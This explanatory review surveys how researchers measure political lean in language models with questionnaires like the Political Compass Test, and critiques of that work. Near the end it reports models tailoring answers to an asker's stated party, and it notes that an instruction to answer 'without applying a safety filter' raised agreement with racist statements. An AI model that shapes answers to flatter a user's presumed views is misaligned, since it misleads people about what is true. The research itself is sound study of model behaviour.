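# Measuring the political bias of language models with questionnaires: the methodological critiques

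## How a questionnaire gives a language model a political score

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since late 2022, researchers have studied whether the models' output favours one political side. A common method is to give a model the statements from a political questionnaire made for voters and score its replies as if a person had answered. The score usually shows a left lean, meaning that the answers fall to the left of a stated reference point, whatever the cause.

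Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release by OpenAI on 30 November 2022. They used two voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties, and the Political Compass Test (PCT), which is not tied to any one country. On the German application, ChatGPT's answers came closest to the positions of the Greens, with a match of 72.4%, and on the PCT they fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. Only 130 of the 630 statements mentioned in the abstract are distinct. The rest are repeats of the German and PCT sets, most of them reordered, negated, made more polite or translated.

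### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Its makers, The Political Compass, launched it in 2001 because they thought a single left-right line worked well enough for economics but misled people about social attitudes. The test therefore gives two scores, one on an economic axis from left to right and one on a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *PRISM* (2024), a paper on auditing models for bias, describes both axes as running from −10 to +10, with left and libertarian at the negative ends.

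The statements cover six topics: one's country and the world (7 statements), the economy (14), personal social values (18), wider society (12), religion (5) and sex (6). *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists them in full. A typical statement is "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so a respondent with no view, or a mixed one, must still agree or disagree.

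The score is a weighted sum of the answers. The website does not publish the weights, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a formula to the resulting scores. The formula's results differed from the official scores by about 0.003 points on sets of answers that had not been used to fit it. According to the formula, 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one, so one changed answer on taxes can move the score further than two on family life.

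The last step is to turn the sums into positions on the chart. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the conversion that Motoki and colleagues reported in their study of ChatGPT:

economic score = (sum of economic weights ÷ 8) + 0.38

social score = (sum of social weights ÷ 19.5) + 2.41

### The prompt and the reply

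A person takes the test on a web page, while a model receives it in a prompt, the text it responds to. In the template that Röttger and colleagues describe, the prompt has up to four parts.

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | What is your opinion on the following proposition? |
| Statement | The rich are too highly taxed. |
| Options | 1) Strongly disagree 2) Disagree 3) Agree 4) Strongly agree |
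| Forced-choice instruction | You have to pick one of the four options. |

Researchers add the last part, the forced choice, because chatbots often respond to a political statement with arguments for both sides or a remark that an AI has no opinions. Such replies can't be scored, since only a valid answer, one that picks exactly one listed option, counts toward the score. The instruction does not work on every model. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers however firmly Röttger and colleagues told them to choose. The same researchers also removed and varied the instruction to test whether it changes the answers.

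Researchers read the reply in several ways. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked for a single digit and cut the output off after five tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. They sent each statement separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They excluded nine of the 3,720 planned requests, eight because of technical failures and one because the reply contained no number. Debevc and colleagues calculated the expected score from the probability the model gave to each of the four option labels, without having it write an answer. A third approach drops the options and collects an open-ended answer, which a person or a second program then classifies as agreement or disagreement.

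How a study handles invalid answers also affects the score. David Rozado's 2024 test of 24 models, one of the studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, repeated each question up to ten times and filled in a random option if there was still no valid answer. Random answers to the PCT average out at the centre of the chart, so a model that often declines to choose would look more moderate than if only its valid answers were counted.

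### From answers to a score

A hypothetical questionnaire has four economic statements, two worded in left-wing terms and two in right-wing terms. Each answer is scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). For a right-wing statement, strong agreement scores +2, agreement +1, disagreement −1 and strong disagreement −2. The signs are reversed for left-wing statements.

| Invented statement | Wording | Model's answer | Score | Score for "agree" every time |
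|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise. | left | strongly agree | −2 | −1 |
| The state should own the railways. | left | disagree | +1 | −1 |
| Taxes on companies should fall. | right | strongly disagree | −2 | +1 |
| Private firms should run more hospitals. | right | disagree | −1 | +1 |
| Total | | | −4 | 0 |

The totals can range from −8 to +8, and this model's −4 indicates a left lean. The last column shows a respondent that agrees with every statement regardless of its content. Its total is zero because there are as many left-worded statements as right-worded ones. If the hospital statement were replaced with a left-worded one, such as "The state should pay for all hospital care", the same respondent would score −2 and appear to lean left. With three right-worded statements and one left-worded, it would score +2 and appear to lean right.

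Survey researchers call this tendency to agree acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in people. The real PCT balances its statements against acquiescence on only one axis. According to Debevc and colleagues, agreement counts as left on nine of the 18 economic statements and as right on the other nine, but the 43 social statements split 12 to 31. Agreeing with every statement therefore gives a neutral economic score but pushes the social score away from the centre.

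Models may not share the human tendency to agree. Braun put yes/no questions about legal texts to five models and found that in English they tended to answer "no", mostly even when "no" meant agreeing. That result may not carry over to political statements with four options, but a tendency to disagree distorts the score on an unbalanced questionnaire as much as a tendency to agree. In the first ChatGPT study, Hartmann and colleagues also tested negated versions of the PCT statements. The score stayed left-libertarian but, as Röttger and colleagues point out, moved substantially towards the centre. Either a response habit or poor handling of negation would produce that shift.

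One remedy is to balance left-worded and right-worded statements in the scoring formula. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) subtract the share of answers that disagree with the left-worded statements from the share that agree. They do the same for the right-worded statements, then subtract the left figure from the right figure and halve the result. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both sides and therefore 0 overall, however many statements each side has. They also present each statement in a reversed form and do not count a model as biased if it agrees with both versions.

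### Repeated runs and different kinds of model

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. It computes probabilities for each fragment of text, and the software draws from them. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most likely fragment, while higher settings make less likely fragments turn up more often. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave the PCT to two OpenAI models 100 times each. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 with a standard deviation of 0.78, and GPT-4 averaged −5.40 with a standard deviation of 0.43. A single run of GPT-3.5 could easily score a point away from its average.

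Part of the gap between those two averages may come from how often each model chose the strongest answers. Across all runs, including some in which the models played a political role, GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" options 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%. Milder answers bring a score closer to zero even if the model takes the same side on every question.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the problem. Repeating a prompt then gives nearly identical answers, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues used four runs at a temperature of 0.5 to see how much the answers varied. Debevc and colleagues found that at low temperatures the uncertainty reappeared as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

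The score also depends on the kind of model. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Chatbots use the resulting tuned models. On three political tests, including the PCT, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that tuned models score left of centre and base models close to the centre, but warns that base models often answer incoherently. Random answers also average out near zero, so a score near zero is weak evidence of moderation until someone has checked the individual answers. Debevc and colleagues did this for a very small tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, and found that half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the same share that random answering would give. In the largest model of the same family, the share was about 70%.

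### How the early studies did it

Röttger and colleagues searched the literature up to 12 February 2024 and found 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test (PCT) on language models. The earliest was by Hartmann and colleagues, although Rozado had already published results in a blog post in December 2022. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to force a choice. Only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested no other model. Eight did not report their generation settings, such as temperature. Six of those eight very likely asked each question once with the temperature above zero, in which case their scores would be based on a single random sample of each answer.

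The scores these studies reported for GPT-3.5 vary widely. In English, the studies that forced the model to choose an answer and obtained a score put it between about −3 and −7 on the economic axis. One study that collected free-text answers and classified them afterwards put it near 0. The studies used different versions of the model, so procedure cannot explain all of the difference, but someone who read only one of these papers could not have known how wide the range was.

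This describes early practice. The 2026 studies by Levy Yeyati and colleagues and by Debevc and colleagues publish their settings, and the Debevc study averages over 300 versions of the prompt for each model. The lean still appears in the newer work. Levy Yeyati and colleagues place GPT-5.2, a much later OpenAI model, at −5.71 on the economic axis and −6.09 on the social axis in English.

### Stable scores and valid ones

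Better procedure can show that a score is stable, meaning that it stays much the same when researchers repeat the test or change details that should not matter. An important part of stability is paraphrase robustness, which means that the answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. A stable score does not establish construct validity, which a test has if it measures what its users say it measures, here a political leaning. For example, a respondent that agrees with everything gets the same left-wing score every time on a questionnaire where agreement mostly counts as left-wing, even though its answers don't reflect a political leaning.

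Faulborn and colleagues doubt the validity of the Political Compass Test (PCT). Its makers have published little about how they developed the statements or whom they tested them on, and some statements are loaded or irrelevant. Faulborn and colleagues compared the PCT with political items from the World Values Survey, an academic survey with a documented design. Tuned models still leaned left, but the PCT exaggerated the lean of some, including GPT-3.5. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed with the PCT statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but it also agreed with a survey item that government should do more to provide for everyone.

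*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test because models lean in the same direction across many different political tests. That is a fair reply to the objection that the lean is a quirk of 62 statements on one website, but a weaker reply to objections that apply to all such tests, such as that they force a choice. It also doesn't settle what a score of zero means. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to treat the centre of the chart as the average view of any present-day public, and as far as they know nobody has substantially revised the statements since 2001.

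### Three readings of a left lean

If a model scores −5 on the economic axis, the obvious interpretation is that it is politically biased, meaning that its answers favour the left on questions where people disagree because their values differ. If so, the model should lean left when the prompt assigns no political identity to it or to the person asking, and it should still lean left when the wording or the questionnaire changes.

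Another possible explanation for the lean is that the model is agreeing with factual consensus. Political questionnaires mix statements about values with claims that evidence can settle. For example, the PCT includes the statement "Astrology accurately explains many things". Only one of the test's 62 statements, about monopolies, has no weight, so rejecting astrology changes a model's political score. If this explanation is right, the lean should shrink once researchers separate the factual statements from the rest.

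The prompt may also have produced the score. Forcing the model to choose an answer may have turned a balanced reply into a partisan one, or the model may have shifted towards the answer it expected the asker to want, which researchers call sycophancy. If so, the score should change when the instruction or the apparent asker changes. All these explanations can be true of the same model, each accounting for part of the score's distance from zero.

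## Comparing a model's answers with its imitation of Democrats and Republicans

Because it is unclear what the centre of the PCT chart represents, *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) compares the model's default answers with those it gives when imitating a Democrat and a Republican. The default answers are those it gives without an assigned political identity. If they are closer to the imitated Democrat's, the model leans left relative to how it imitates the two parties' supporters.

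### The design and the main result

A single prompt contained all 62 PCT statements. For each one, the model had to return the statement, its own choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice, in that order and without explanation. The model therefore gave its "default" answer to a prompt that already named both parties.

Motoki and colleagues ran the prompt 100 times, shuffled the statements each time and coded the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Repetition mattered, because answers to the same statement under the same identity often ranged over the whole scale. To steady the averages they used bootstrapping: a program drew 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, took the mean, and did this 1,000 times. They then fitted a straight line through the 62 pairs of means:

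default answer = constant + slope × imitated partisan's answer

In a regression with one explanatory variable, the standardized slope equals the correlation, which runs from −1 (the two sets of answers move in opposite directions) to 1 (they move together).

| Imitated partisan | Standardized slope | Raw slope | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.957 | 0.838 | 0.123 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.935 | 0.601 | 0.478 |
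| Average Republican | −0.118 (not significant) | −0.193 | 1.679 |
| Radical Republican | −0.859 | −0.916 | 2.793 |

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, objected that the PCT is not a validated research tool. Faulborn and colleagues share this doubt. Motoki and colleagues addressed it in their paper, arguing that each question serves as its own control because the model responds to the same statements under every identity, and that the method only requires the answers to depend on politics. They also got similar results from a second online questionnaire.

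The defence works against complaints about scoring, since the main result does not use the PCT's weights or axes. It works less well against complaints about the choice of statements, because a correlation over 62 statements depends on which statements were chosen. The result also depends on how well the model imitates partisans.

### Correlation is not distance

Suppose a Democrat answers four questions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a model answers them 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the model's answers are all within 0.3 of the middle of the scale. A high correlation shows that two respondents rank the statements in a similar order, but their answers can still differ considerably.

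On question 58, for example, which is about letting same-sex couples adopt, the model's mean answer was 1.95 by default, 2.29 when imitating the average Democrat and 1.16 when imitating the average Republican. The default answer is about 70% of the way from the Republican answer to the Democratic one, which is a milder lean than a coefficient of 0.957 suggests.

The measure is also skewed toward the Democrat. The imitated Democrat's answers vary nearly twice as much from statement to statement as the imitated Republican's, so they have more influence on how an average of the two varies. The published means imply that a respondent who took the exact midpoint between the two partisans on every statement would correlate at about 0.85 with the Democrat and only 0.23 with the Republican. Motoki and colleagues expect an unbiased model to have a slope of zero with both, so this respondent would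 fail their test.

They also misread the constant as the average disagreement between the default and the partisan. The constant is the default answer that the line predicts where the partisan's answer is 0. For the radical Republican it is 2.793, near the top of the scale, but where that partisan averages 1.5, the line predicts a default answer of 1.42, so the two barely disagree.

Plain distances between answers are a better guide than correlations, and they still show a left lean. Across the 62 statements, the default answers are on average 0.18 points from the imitated Democrat's and 0.65 points from the imitated Republican's, on a scale that spans three points. They are closer to the Democrat's on 58 statements. The left lean does not depend on using correlation, though its apparent strength does.

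### Do the checks support the imitations?

Motoki and colleagues knew that the imitations might be poor and ran several checks. In the first, they asked the model to imitate radical Democrats and Republicans, expecting its answers to move further in the same direction. They mostly did. On same-sex adoption, for instance, the Republican mean fell from 1.16 to 0.77 and the Democratic mean rose from 2.29 to 2.54.

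Question 1 does not fit. It states that economic globalisation should serve humanity before transnational corporations, and agreement counts as left-wing. The average Republican scored 2.41, above the average Democrat's 2.01, while the radical Republican scored 0.81, which means the radical disagreed with a statement that the average Republican agreed with. When Motoki and colleagues repeated the test on a scale from 0 to 10, the average Republican scored 4.34 on this question, slightly on the side of disagreement. The imitated average Republican, one of the study's two reference points, could therefore switch between agreeing and disagreeing when the answer scale changed. The radical check shows that the model can produce a recognisable right-winger when asked for a radical one. It is weaker evidence that the model imitates the average Republican accurately, and the change in correlation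 from −0.118 to −0.859 suggests that it may not.

The placebo check used neutral questions, on which the imitated Democrat and Republican should agree equally with the model's default answers. They did, so the method does not find a partisan gap everywhere. But the model wrote the questions, and although Motoki and colleagues checked them by hand, some are not obviously neutral in the United States. One is "People would rather use public transportation than drive a car", and others concern eco-friendly products and diverse communities. Nearly all are about what people in general prefer, and a Democrat and a Republican could easily agree on that.

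The pattern was at least as strong in Brazil and the United Kingdom. The model's default answers correlated at 0.97 with its imitation of a supporter of Lula, the left-wing Brazilian president, and at 0.98 with its imitation of a Labour supporter. The negative correlations with imitated right-wing supporters were stronger than with the imitated average Republican. These results make it less likely that a quirk of American party labels explains the pattern, but they rely on the same kind of imitation.

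The profession check weakens the case for the method more than Motoki and colleagues acknowledge. They had the model answer as members of six professions whose politics are known from other research. Its answers as a journalist correlated at 0.94 with its answers as a Democrat, although the largest group of American journalists call themselves middle of the road. Its answers as a member of the military were closer to its answers as a Democrat than to those as a Republican, the reverse of the real pattern. Motoki and colleagues count these misses as further evidence of a Democratic bias. But they are also evidence that the model imitates groups badly, so its imitation of Republicans may be inaccurate too.

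### The objections of Narayanan, Kapoor and Fraser

The study appeared in August 2023. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rebuttal, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, on AI Snake Oil. In a separate post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT’s Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*, Narayanan listed four flaws in the study and called each fatal by itself, though they are not equally serious.

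Their first complaint is that the study tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that people could call from their own programs, rather than ChatGPT. Motoki and colleagues justified the choice by noting that OpenAI described ChatGPT as based on the GPT-3.5 series, to which this model belongs. The objection applies more to the paper's title than to its finding, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both landed in the left-libertarian quarter when Weber and colleagues gave them the PCT. But Weber and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could match all four political positions they assigned to it and was better at this than GPT-3.5, so comparing models' answers with their own imitations means using a different standard for each model.

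When Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the 62 statements, GPT-4 declined on 52 and answered directly on five, while GPT-3.5 declined on 33 and answered directly on 24. When given multiple-choice options and told to pick one, both answered directly about 80% of the time. With the study's prompt, the model never declined. They suspect this was because of the prompt's rigid output format, since developers train models to follow such formats so that other software can read the replies. The refusal counts don't contradict the study's numbers, because they come from different models. But they weaken its warning that ChatGPT could sway voters, since most people don't ask a chatbot questions in such a rigid format.

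Putting every question in one prompt makes the measurement itself faulty. A language model's earlier answers become part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so the 62 answers in one reply are not independent. Worse, each line puts the default answer next to both partisan answers, and the study's result is the relationship between these answers. Shuffling the statements spreads the effect without removing it. Repeating the prompt 100 times doesn't help either, because averaging and bootstrapping reduce random variation but not errors that every run shares.

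Colin Fraser found what looks like such an error. The study shuffled the statements but always named the Democrat before the Republican. In posts quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*, Fraser reports getting the study's result from ChatGPT only when the Democrat came first. When the Republican came first, ChatGPT agreed more often with the Republican. Overall, it agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, late in the long prompt, the model seems to stop following the task and answer every question the same way.

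This is the most damaging objection, because it offers another explanation for the central result and none of the study's checks rules it out. The placebo test could not have detected the problem, because in it the model's answers as a Democrat and as a Republican were similar whichever came first. Fraser tested a different model, so the size of the effect in text-davinci-003 remains uncertain. Fraser's finding also doesn't challenge the left lean found in studies whose prompts mention no party, such as the default runs by Weber and colleagues. But it removes most of the reason to treat 0.957 and −0.118 as measurements of that lean.

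The last objection is that the benchmark was the model's own imitation of partisans. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI made the same point to the Science Media Centre, saying that if ChatGPT is bad at playing partisans, it will look biased even when it isn't. For example, if its imitation of a Republican is a caricature, even moderate default answers would look far from Republican ones. Only data from real people can show whether the default answers are biased or the imitation is inaccurate.

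### Real partisans as the benchmark

Such data already existed for the same model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 demographic groups on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

For each question, their measure is the distance between the model's probabilities for the options and the shares of a group choosing them, meaning how far one set must shift to match the other. A perfect match gives an alignment score of 1. On a question with four options, if everyone in the group picks the first and the model always picks the second, the shift is one step out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

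In the survey comparison, text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals, 0.705 with moderates and 0.683 with conservatives. The model leans in the direction that Motoki and colleagues reported, but the gap between liberals and conservatives is only 0.038. The two studies' scales measure different things, so we cannot use these scores to calculate how far off either study is. Still, the survey scores look nothing like a near-identical match with one party and no relation to the other.

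The model was a mediocre match for every group in the survey data because, on most questions, it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as close to caricature. On religion, it matched conservatives best. Telling models to answer as a particular group brought them only modestly closer to that group's real answers, and they still matched some groups better than others. This is direct evidence against using a model's imitation of partisans as a substitute for surveying them.

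Newer models still lean Democratic when their answers are compared with those of surveyed voters. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and placed models and voters on one scale. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model fell on the Democratic side. Some were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and the most conservative were close to the average weak Democrat. The prompt told the models to pretend to be a US voter, but most answers stayed the same without that instruction.

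### The 2025 follow-up

The original team also went on to compare GPT-4 with real respondents. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel had GPT-4 answer a Pew quiz 200 times as an "average American". They compared its answers on 19 items with those of Pew's respondents, defining the left as people who felt warmly towards Biden and coldly towards Trump. Regressing GPT-4's answers on the left's gave a slope of 0.752, compared with 0.447 for the real average American's answers. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's average American is too far left.

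Their earlier measure gives the opposite ranking, with the real public closer to the left than GPT-4 is. The share of variation explained is 0.538 for GPT-4 and 0.634 for the public, which correspond to correlations of about 0.73 and 0.80. GPT-4 has the steeper slope because its answers vary more from question to question than a national average, which blends left and right. The coefficients alone are not enough to determine which of the two is nearer to the left in distance.

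A second test replaced the quiz with short essays on the same 19 themes, written from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. A text-comparison program scored the general essays as closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, including US military supremacy, with two ties. The model wrote the partisan essays itself, just as it had produced the partisan quiz answers.

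| Objection to the 2023 study | Does the 2025 study meet it? |
|---|---|
| It tested an older model, not ChatGPT | Largely: it used GPT-4, though partly outside the ChatGPT interface |
| The prompt forced answers | In part: the essays are free text, but the quiz still demands a choice |
| All questions shared one prompt | No, not in the quiz |
| The Democrat always came first | Yes, in the quiz: each prompt names only one identity |
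| The model supplied the partisans | Yes in the quiz, no in the essays |

In the main text, Motoki and colleagues respond to Röttger and colleagues' complaint that questionnaires are unrealistic, but do not address the posts by Narayanan, Kapoor or Fraser. A drawback of the new benchmark is that GPT-4 never gives a default answer, because "average American" is itself a role. If GPT-4 places that American too far left, the cause may be its own left lean or an inaccurate estimate of the public's views, and the quiz results are not enough to determine which.

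## Testing whether the score survives a change of prompt

A comparison with real voters shows which voters a model answers like, but only for the prompt used. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much PCT results depend on the prompt. They used ten chat models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr (which is based on Mistral), and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the temperature to zero to rule out random variation.

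### With and without a forced choice

In the first experiment, each model received the 62 statements and the four options but no instruction to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers, and the remaining GPT version gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. The older version of Mistral 7B had the highest share, at 75.8%.

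Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies and found that only six refused outright to answer. The model's inability to express an opinion was stressed in 95, and 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. The high rate of invalid replies matches Narayanan and Kapoor's hand counts. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, its choice reveals little about the model. This is convincing for the 63 two-sided replies but less so for the 22 one-sided ones, where a forced choice may only record a position the model was already arguing for.

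The second experiment added one of four instructions to the prompt. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label of an option, and the next said that it had to pick one. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die. Under every instruction, at least 80.6% of the answers from both versions of GPT-3.5 were valid, while GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned a lost job. The older Mistral gave only valid answers under all four.

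These figures are shares of valid answers, so they show that compliance changes with the method of forcing. The paper presents them as evidence that the answers themselves change, but they do not show whether a model that complies with two different instructions picks the same side both times. The remaining experiments used only the older Mistral and the newer GPT-3.5, because no others gave enough valid answers. The study's findings on rewording therefore come from two unusually compliant models.

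### Ten wordings of one question

In the third experiment, Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows the shifts they highlight.

| Model | Opening question | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | How do you perceive… | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | State your opinion on… | −3.2 | −4.4 |
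| Mistral 7B | What is your perspective on… | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How do you perceive… | −6.0 | −3.5 |

The paper describes the change in GPT-3.5 as making it look 117.1% more left-leaning. A percentage of this kind depends on how close to zero the model started. Mistral moved further on the economic axis, by 2.4 points against 1.7, yet its percentage is only 65.6%. The distance between the two positions on the chart is easier to interpret. For GPT-3.5 it is

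√(1.7² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.0 points

and for Mistral it is 2.9, on a chart that is 20 points wide and 20 high. That is a large shift for a change of a few words. Röttger and colleagues point out that it exceeds the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test makers' own chart for 2020, although a chart that puts those two less than three points apart is a questionable yardstick. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the size of the lean more than on its direction.

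Individual answers were less stable than the quadrant of the chart where each model landed. GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". A statement counts as contradictory even if only one of its ten answers goes against the other nine. The temperature of zero also makes answers more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so these counts probably include many statements on which the model was nearly tied between two options.

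### Open-ended answers and one-way flips

The fourth experiment removed the answer options and had the models respond in free text to ten situations, such as writing a blog post, speaking on a podcast or answering a reporter. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones in 99% to 100% of a sample. The prompts still required a clear stance, so the experiment did not test what the models would do if they were free to stay neutral.

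GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement flipped the other way. Röttger and colleagues report that the flips generally made the models more right-leaning and more libertarian.

A response habit could produce the same pattern without any change in politics. If a model agrees too readily when it sees options, or disagrees too readily when it writes an essay, its answers will flip only from agreement to disagreement. Agreement counts as authoritarian on 31 of the 43 social statements, so if these flips were spread evenly across the statements, about 72% of the social changes would be libertarian. In fact, 11 of 13 were libertarian for GPT-3.5 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. On the economic axis, where left-worded and right-worded statements balance, 4 of 6 changes went right for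 GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral, but there were too few changes to distinguish these results from an even split.

The free-text answers also contain more disagreement than a consistent political position would explain. Someone who took the left-libertarian side every time would disagree with 40 of the 61 scored statements, or 66%, but 79% of the replies in the hand-labelled free-text sample disagreed. Röttger and colleagues mention this general tendency, but one cannot tell from their data how much of the change came from too much agreement in one format and how much from too much disagreement in the other. The reversed statements that Faulborn and colleagues use could help separate the two.

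Newer comparisons of multiple-choice and free-text scores find partial agreement. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the two kinds of score from seven models correlate at 0.58 and fall on the same political side in 70.6% of matched cases. Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer first and then pick the matching option. In ordinary chat mode, scores were about 0.7 points further left and more libertarian than with direct multiple choice, but the comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model and the true difference could be zero. The result doesn't support the idea that free text generally moves models to the right.

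Based on their results, Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models the way people use them and accompany every result with extensive robustness tests. IssueBench, a later set of realistic writing requests, follows the first recommendation. They also recommend making local claims, such as that a model scored left under a given set of prompts, instead of global claims about its values.

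### Later tests of wording, language and answer order

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the same ten wordings to four small open models. Temperature and similar generation settings barely affected the scores, while wording had a significant effect on economic scores and a less consistent one on social scores. They also trained the models further on small political and neutral datasets. Both kinds shifted the scores, but the political datasets did not do so more reliably than the neutral ones.

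Kamal and colleagues argue that this undermines the test, because people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae or when someone rephrases a question. The point about formulae is fair, but the one about rephrasing is too strong. Survey researchers have long known that wording affects people's answers, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, though they judge models to be much less stable than people. Statistical significance also doesn't show that an effect is large enough to change a conclusion.

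In a September 2026 study, Debevc and colleagues measured how much scores change with the prompt. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and option order. The standard deviation of scores across the 14 languages was often 0.5 to 0.8 points. This measures typical variation, so it is not directly comparable to the three-point gap between two of Röttger's ten wordings. Averaged over all the combinations, the larger models still scored as left-libertarian.

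An instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much bigger effect. In chat mode, it moved the social scores of all 12 model variants towards authoritarian, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with the statement that one's own race is superior rose by 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale. A researcher who uses such wording to prevent refusals would therefore also be measuring its effect. The result doesn't show that scores change under paraphrasing, because this instruction changes the task.

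The order of the options also affects the score. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis and zero on the economic one. They call this an authoritarian shift when the list begins with "strongly disagree", but the sign appears to be reversed. Agreement counts as authoritarian on most social statements, so rejecting them all should look libertarian. The usual PCT order could therefore make a model that prefers the first option look libertarian. Debevc and colleagues cancel out the order effect by reversing the options and their labels in a balanced way, and the larger models' lean remains after the correction.

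Stability varies by issue and by model. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that the stance held across prompting strategies in 118 of 216 model-issue pairs. The prompt's language had the most influence. Evidence is mixed on whether newer models are steadier, as Röttger and colleagues thought they might be. Aldahoul and colleagues compared answers to an original prompt and three rewordings using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means chance-level agreement. The average was 0.96 for GPT-4o but 0.80 for the newer GPT-5.4, almost the same as the 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

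### When the asker has a party

A prompt can also change the answers by indicating who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,540 Pew survey questions, a 25-question political quiz from Pew, and the PCT. For the survey questions, they calculated whether each model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

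All six models leaned left on all three instruments by default. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties and put this sentence before each: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They also used a matching sentence for a progressive Democrat.

| Asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats, across the six models |
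|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University AI researcher | within 5 percentage points of each model's default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

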